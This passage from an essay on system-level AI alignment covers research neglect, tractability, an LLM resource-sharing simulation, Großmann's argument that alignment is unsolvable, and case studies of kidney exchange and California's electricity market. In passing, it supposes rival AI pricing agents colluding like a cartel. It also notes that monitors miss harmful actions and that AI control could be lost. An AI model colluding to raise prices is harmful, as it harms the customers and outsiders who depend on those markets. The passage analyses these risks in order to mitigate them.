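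Companies can also miss risks that don't fit their categories. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* finds them surprisingly diligent about mapping the dangers of their technology, but argues that some dangers remain "orphans" for this reason. The tenants' high rents would be an example, since no list of a model's faults would include them.

### Did early funders set the agenda?

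Much of the early money for AI safety came from people who worried that a single very capable system would escape human control. The most important of these funders was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The safety papers from the three conferences credit it in 120 acknowledgements, compared with 10 for the next philanthropic funder. *TAIS RFP Research Areas*, the list of topics for Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals, shows its interest in individual models. One topic is finding inputs that make an AI competently pursue undesirable goals, rather than merely make a mistake.

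This probably doesn't explain most of the neglect, because most safety researchers without known ties to these funders also chose to work on single models. The conference papers provide rough evidence. About 600 of roughly 2,300 safety papers have a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder, which leaves about 1,700 without one. Even if all 45 papers on multi-agent safety were among those 1,700, they would make up less than 3% of them.

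Early funders could still have had an indirect influence by shaping what counts as AI safety. A paper on cooperation between agents that doesn't mention misaligned AI might not be among the 2,328 papers. The test also can't detect whether researchers chose their subject in the hope of a later grant. It makes the funders' fears unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out some effect.

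### Measurement, disciplines and tractability

Arb Research says its survey mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that researchers can already write papers about. A single model is convenient to study because a researcher can ask it a thousand questions, change one thing in its training and ask them again. A researcher studying whether AI is weakening a parliament has no matching parliament to compare it with.

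The outputs listed for "Aligning what?" fit this explanation, since they include several essays and a podcast interview, and few report experiments. Work on groups of agents, where researchers can score results in simulations, has grown much faster. The joint call puts test environments first among its priorities, which suggests its funders see measurement as an obstacle they can remove.

Researchers who cross disciplines face a related problem, because an economist may find the computer science unfamiliar and a machine-learning conference may have nobody suited to review the economics. If this explanation is right, much of the work should exist under other names, as the broad counts suggest. Schmidt Sciences had more than 300 applicants for its 19 grants on AI and jobs, so plenty of economists were interested in the effects of AI. It is less clear that alignment researchers read their results.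 The list for "Aligning what?" includes a paper on collective intelligence with authors from several fields, so some people already work across disciplines.

The last explanation is that funders have considered system-level problems and decided that research is unlikely to solve them. Funders rarely publish their reasons for rejecting projects, so the evidence is indirect. The joint call's criteria include whether an application's milestones are feasible, and it funds work on agents' identities, monitoring and test environments rather than reforms of democracy or the economy. A funder that thought the technical parts of the problem were easier would choose these topics. But so would a company that sells agents, because they help its business, so the pattern fits the product explanation equally well.

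The shift of 2026 best supports the explanations based on products and blame. Agents became commercially important, companies began to study their own teams, and a group of funders offered to pay for research on agents with different owners. Better simulations probably helped too, because they turned vague worries about groups into experiments that a small team could publish. Doubts about tractability and fears of a single AI are long-standing, so either could explain the timing only if it had suddenly weakened.

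### The neglect of resilience

Research on interacting agents is only one part of system-level work. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) argues that governments should aim above all for a society that can withstand shocks from AI, adapt and recover. It criticises governments' wait-and-see approach to AI and compares it with the failure to prepare for social media.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and say alignment is only one part of what society needs. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think safety can depend on making every model behave well or on keeping the best ones from people who would misuse them. They also expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society, which makes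 institutions worth improving as well as protecting.

For example, AI may discover drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need for safety. Some enthusiasts ignore this delay, while sceptics point it out but go no further. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask whether testing could become faster without becoming less safe.

The claim that system-level research is neglected comes from the announcement of STABL, a non-profit that will work on these questions, so the people making the claim have an interest in the gap they describe. The main counts of safety research can't show whether they are right, because those counts exclude most work on resilience. Spending on computer security and public health also makes society more resilient to AI, whether or not anyone had AI in mind.

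*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, offers a reason why governments might neglect the subject. It argues that resilience requires patient, ordinary policymaking, which the American federal government does badly. Politicians also find it easier to justify a rule for a few AI companies than changes across society. The essay estimates that restricting access to the best models would delay the spread of their capabilities by at most a few months, and recommends using any delay to prepare.

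This resembles the problem of blame between companies. A government that restricts a model can show what it did, but when a hospital keeps working through a cyberattack, nobody has a dramatic event to take credit for. The new funding in 2026 does little to correct this. The joint call excludes research that advocates particular policies or laws, and all four of its priorities concern networks of agents rather than the hospitals, courts and schools that will have to cope with them.

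## Whether system-level alignment is a tractable research problem

Research cannot solve some system-level problems, and funders are right to be skeptical about those. A problem is tractable if it has a defined goal, a measure of progress, something researchers can change, feedback soon enough to learn from, and someone able and willing to apply the result.

The economist Tayfun Sönmez (2024), in *Minimalist Market Design*, similarly advises colleagues who want to improve real institutions to look for cases where the people involved have clear objectives and the existing system is flawed but worth keeping. Sönmez also borrows the sociologist Duncan Watts's idea of choosing "modular" problems, which researchers can tackle in progressively harder versions. In *Should social science be more solution-oriented?*, Watts (2017) complains that social scientists have produced a huge number of theories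 about human behaviour without reconciling them, and argues for starting from practical problems instead.

System-level alignment covers several kinds of problem, which do very differently on the five tests.

| Problem | Goal | Measure | What researchers can change | Feedback | Who applies the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team of agents under one owner | Set by the owner | Test scores | Roles, instructions, models | Hours or days | The owner |
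| A market of agents with many owners | Partly agreed, such as no price-fixing | Prices and records of deals | Entry rules, identities, penalties | Days to months | A platform or regulator, if owners can't go elsewhere |
| Firms and their regulators | Set by law but disputed | Accidents, prices, complaints | Liability, licences, inspections | Years | Legislatures and courts, often against lobbying |
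| A whole society | Contested | None that people agree on | Many things, but rarely one at a time | Decades | Nobody with authority over all of it |

Aligning a team under one owner meets every test of tractability. For example, adding a safety lead to a team of programmers measurably improved its work, and a company could copy the arrangement immediately. But a better-run team can still harm outsiders, as a cartel's agents would.

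Alignment is least tractable for whole societies, but some of their problems divide into smaller ones. For example, nobody can measure how much influence humanity has lost to AI, but a government can test whether one agency could still make its decisions without AI.

### Do researchers know what they are aiming for?

One reason for doubt is that alignment researchers often don't define their goal. Dönmez and Falenska found 281 papers on sociotechnical alignment among 37,260 abstracts of language-technology papers published between 2022 and August 2025. When annotators labelled what each paper was trying to achieve, the most common label was "underspecified", which meant that the abstract didn't clearly state a target.

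Some of those papers may define their target later in the text. But Dönmez and Falenska also read the papers on values, morals and culture closely, and found that many used these terms loosely or didn't make clear whose judgements counted. The review shows that single-model work can be vague too, but it covers one research community and concerns how models behave, so it provides little direct evidence about research on markets or institutions.

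Dönmez and Falenska recommend that researchers state what behaviour they want, which standard it comes from and whose judgements it represents. System-level researchers could do the same, for example by replacing the goal of "a housing market that serves everyone" with "rents no more than 5% above the competitive level", which they can measure. Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge that such precision doesn't settle which standard should prevail. Landlords and tenants could understand the 5% target and still disagree about it.

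### Can simulated agents stand in for people?

Researchers can't run the same country twice under different laws. They can compare regions or introduce a rule in stages, but both take time, so many use simulations with language models instead. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, argue that these simulations leave out what makes cooperation difficult. Cooperation is a problem only for someone who could gain by acting against the group, whereas a language model learns to predict text and loses nothing if the fishing village it describes runs out of fish.

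They expect language models to simulate the spread of opinions, conventions and new words fairly well, because these depend mostly on how people influence one another. They don't expect the same for bargaining, punishment or the design of institutions. If they are right, simulations are weakest on many of the questions that system-level researchers most want to answer.

Their pilot experiment used 540 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick or Amazon Nova Pro. Groups of four drew supplies from a shared store over eight rounds. In one version, the instructions described the payoffs but nothing carried over between rounds. In another, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, lost 20 units a round, and dropped out if the reserve reached zero. An agent had to take an average of at least 13.75 units a round to survive.

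Many agents took too little. Depending on the model, between 22% and 32% of the agents with a reserve ran out, and Claude's agents took an average of 13.4. After the game, each surviving agent stated how much it would take at different levels of use by the others. None chose to take the maximum at every level, whereas about 30% of people in a well-known common-fund experiment were free riders.

The agents did respond to consequences in some ways. When others took little, Llama agents without a reserve said they would take 30 units or more, while those with one said they would take about 18, close to what they needed to survive. Claude agents without a reserve took 17.7 more units in the final round than in the middle of the game, while those with one took 6.0 more. If the simulation had stopped one round earlier, the Claude agents without a reserve would have looked much more restrained.

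The absence of free riding proves little, because the agents had no real conflict of interest. Every agent received whatever it requested, no agent's request could harm another, and the store always refilled. Downes and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their figure for humans comes from a different game. The bankruptcies are more informative, because the agents behaved as if they were following a familiar story about sharing scarce supplies, even though under the game's rules restraint helped no one else and bankrupted the agents who showed it. But the pilot can't show whether this behavior came from the way models learn or from the design of the game.

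The objection matters most when models stand in for people such as voters, managers or regulators. A researcher can study how copies of Claude will behave in a market by testing them directly, whether or not they resemble people, though the test still needs realistic rules and consequences. Simulation is therefore much better evidence about teams and markets of AI agents than about whole societies.

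### Großmann's case against a final solution

Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence poses a broader challenge in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), arguing that alignment has no stable target, that nobody can guarantee a system will meet a target even if people agree on one, and that success with one system doesn't carry over to the society around it.

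People's values conflict and change, and AI may help to change them. Someone who gets used to AI making decisions may come to approve of it, so a system could appear better aligned without having improved. Großmann calls this "performative target shift". Judging AI by its results doesn't solve this problem. If an AI system had in 2000 invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, its developers would probably have called the system aligned. If transformers later caused severe harm, anyone judging by results would have to call the same act misaligned in hindsight.

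Großmann considers principles chosen by a fair process more plausible than one correct set of values, but raises the familiar objection that someone must then define a fair process. Still, even though people disagree about values in general, nearly everyone shares many narrower goals, such as treating patients with sepsis.

Großmann argues that developers can't expect general guarantees even with a fixed target. For sufficiently powerful systems, no procedure can determine in every case whether the system will always meet a given requirement. Monitors miss some harmful actions, and training relies on imperfect substitutes for what people want. Useful knowledge can also be dangerous. If a model has information about a secret flaw in a function, it may avoid that function when asked to build a secure chat program, and its odd workaround could reveal the flaw to an attacker. Rare failures also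 add up, since a system that fails once in a million uses will fail 1,000 times a day if people use it a billion times a day.

The mathematical results concern the worst case, and Großmann accepts that developers can solve narrow problems under restricted conditions. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its argument. A developer who reduces failures from 1,000 a day to ten has made real progress, even without any guarantee.

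Großmann finally argues that developers have to establish alignment again at each level. For example, a police force's software might send officers where it predicts crime. The officers record more crime there because they are present, so the software sends more of them, even if crime is no worse than elsewhere. Each prediction follows from the data, but the police and the software together produce a harmful loop. Aligning a whole group of agents doesn't solve the problem either, because the group then has to deal with people, companies and governments. Success at one level may still help at the next, but it doesn't guarantee success there.

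### Does the argument defeat system-level work too?

Großmann's argument applies to any system-level agenda that promises a permanent solution. A society contains more disagreement than a single company does, and nobody can stop it from changing while they test a remedy. Full-stack alignment is especially vulnerable to this argument because it aims to preserve people's values through every layer from the individual to the market. Research on a fine for collusion or a better way to divide tasks is less vulnerable because it promises much less.

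But if alignment has to be established again at each level, that is also a reason to work on each level. Großmann calls for continuous monitoring of AI's effects on society, clear responsibility for what agents do, and spending now to make institutions more resilient. If agents began to flood a public body with submissions, for example, their developers and the body would work out a response together. People can improve these system-level measures even if the work is never finished.

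Whether reducing harm without eliminating it counts as solving the problem depends on the kind of harm. Hospitals never finish preventing infections, but they can still cut the number of patients who die from them. Where people can recover from failures, a lasting reduction in the rate of harm is enough.

The standard is higher for irreversible harm, because holding the yearly risk steady is not enough. If society had a 1% chance each year of permanently losing control of AI, the chance of losing it within a century would be about 63%. If better management halved the yearly risk every ten years, the total risk would never exceed about 18%.

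The prospect of extinction makes managing alignment indefinitely hard to accept. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's demand that AI development stop until the alignment problem is solved. If he is right that no final solution is coming, that halt would be permanent. Großmann concludes instead that waiting for a solution could delay measures people need now. His argument about guarantees doesn't settle which response is right, because that depends on how likely the irreversible harms are.

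### Kidney exchange

Kidney exchange is a good counterexample to some sceptics' claim that societies resist engineering altogether. Many patients have a relative or friend who is willing to give them a kidney but is biologically incompatible. If each of two patients could accept the other's donor, the pairs can swap donors and both patients receive a kidney.

A surgeon proposed such swaps in 1986, and a South Korean hospital began arranging them in 1991. American hospitals carried out only a handful before 2004, mainly because they had no organised way to find matching pairs. Some patients found each other by talking in dialysis rooms. Sönmez, Alvin Roth and Utku Ünver then worked out how to find swaps systematically in a large pool.

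At first, doctors relied mostly on closed loops of two or three patient-donor pairs, operating on everyone at the same time so that no donor could back out after their own patient had received a kidney. Later, most transplants came from chains. A chain starts when someone donates to a stranger. The stranger's own donor then gives to the next patient, and so on.

*Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) reports that American exchanges were enabling about 800 transplants a year. The *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* (Lentine, Smith and colleagues) puts exchanges' share of living-donor kidney transplants at 23.4% in 2024, or about 1,500 of 6,419. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier estimates that each transplant saves more than $270,000 in medical costs compared with dialysis.

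Even this success is incomplete. Agarwal and colleagues found that 62% of exchange transplants involved patients and donors from the same hospital, although a larger pool offers better matches. Fixing the market's failures would have produced another 240 to 500 transplants a year.

Suppose a hospital has two pairs that can swap with each other. If it sent them to a national pool, each pair might also enable a transplant for a hard-to-match patient elsewhere, making four transplants instead of two. The hospital's own patients would gain nothing from the extra two, and the hospital would have more paperwork and expense. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) describes withholding easy matches as free riding. Agarwal and colleagues propose giving hospitals points for the extra transplants their pairs make possible, which would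 raise their own patients' chances of a match. *Fragmentation of Matching Markets and How Economics Can Help Integrate Them* (2025) reports that the American market is still split among several exchanges and individual hospitals.

### California's electricity market

In 1996, California passed a law meant to lower electricity prices through competition, but it failed. *Causes and Lessons of the California Electricity Crisis* (Farmer, Zimmerman and Cohen, 2001), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, describes how the plan required three large utilities to sell half of their fossil-fuel capacity. It also discouraged them from signing long-term contracts, so they bought about half of their power at short-term market prices. The state also froze the prices that most of their customers paid. Lawmakers expected wholesale prices to fall because the western states had about 20% more generating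 capacity than they needed.

By the summer of 2000, growth and hot weather had increased California's demand for electricity, and a shortage of hydropower had reduced supply. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, found that wholesale spending rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion a year later. They compared actual prices with those in a market where every plant sold electricity whenever the price exceeded its costs. They estimated that 59% of the increase, or about $4.1 billion, came from sellers' ability to raise prices. The estimate may include some effects of confusion and bad judgement.

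A seller doesn't have to be large to raise prices when customers can't easily cut back. Suppose a company can produce 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity an hour at a cost of $30 each. If it sells them all at $50, it makes a profit of $20,000 an hour. If it holds back 100 and the shortage raises the price to $80, its profit rises to $45,000.

The retail price freeze made matters worse, because utilities had to sell power for less than they paid and most customers had no reason to cut their use. One utility went bankrupt, and rolling blackouts spread across the state. California authorised $13 billion in bonds to buy electricity itself. NBER's *California's Failed Electric Power Industry Reforms* adds that long-term contracts left the state owing tens of billions of dollars.

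Engineering an electricity market was possible. Harvard Magazine's *The California Meltdown* (2001) points to similar reforms that succeeded elsewhere in the United States and in Norway and New Zealand. Hogan's *Electricity Market Design* (2019) also traces California's crisis to the market's design. Farmer and colleagues think California never achieved deregulation, so deregulation itself did not fail.

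### Why did one design work and the other fail?

Participants held something back in both markets, hospitals their easiest matches and power companies their electricity. The consequences were very different.

| Condition | Kidney exchange | California electricity | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the participants gain together? | Yes, every patient in a swap gets a kidney | Sellers gained from buyers' losses | Usually within one owner's team, less often between rivals |
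| Can the design start small? | Yes, with two pairs | The plan covered most of the state's customers | Yes, in a closed test market |
| What happens when participants hold back? | Fewer transplants than possible, but more than without exchange | High prices and blackouts | It depends how much people rely on the market |
| Who can correct the rules? | The exchanges, though they can't compel hospitals | State and federal regulators, who were slow to act | One owner for a team, often nobody across companies |

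Starting small isn't always necessary. Sönmez describes how in 2005 Feeding America, a charity that supplies food banks, replaced its whole system for sharing out food with a twice-daily auction. But its food banks had a common purpose, unlike California's power companies and their customers.

A team of agents under one owner is most like kidney exchange, with the further advantage that developers can run it thousands of times before anyone depends on it. Rival companies' pricing agents are more like California's electricity generators. Borenstein and colleagues note that electricity companies meet in the market every day and have similar costs, which makes collusion easier. Rival agents that run on the same model may be even more alike, and they can respond to one another within seconds.

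These comparisons favour introducing agent markets first where everyone involved can gain, and keeping a way to obtain essential goods outside them. One body should have the power to change the rules quickly. Even a good design would need revision, because new models may find ways to exploit it that earlier ones missed.

### Is political will the real obstacle?

California's experience supports the view that governments usually know enough but fail to act. Between August 1998 and March 1999, the electricity market's own monitors reported concerns about how it was working. In June 1999, one of their committees recommended giving utilities more freedom to sign long-term contracts. Federal regulators didn't tell the utilities to negotiate such contracts until December 2000, six months after wholesale prices had risen above the frozen retail price.

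Research can still help by making a solution easier to accept. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that forcing hospitals to join national exchanges could bring most of the possible gain. If that is politically impossible, they recommend rewarding hospitals better and helping with their costs. In the landlords' town, tenants would gain more from competitive rents than the landlords would lose, so a council could compensate the landlords in full and still leave tenants better off. Tenants might reasonably object, however, to paying landlords to stop overcharging them.

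A good design also needs public support to last. In 1999, Seattle replaced its method of assigning children to schools with one that gave parents less reason to misstate their preferences. The city did little to explain the change, and most people didn't learn of it until 2008. Within a few years, Seattle had gone back to the old method.
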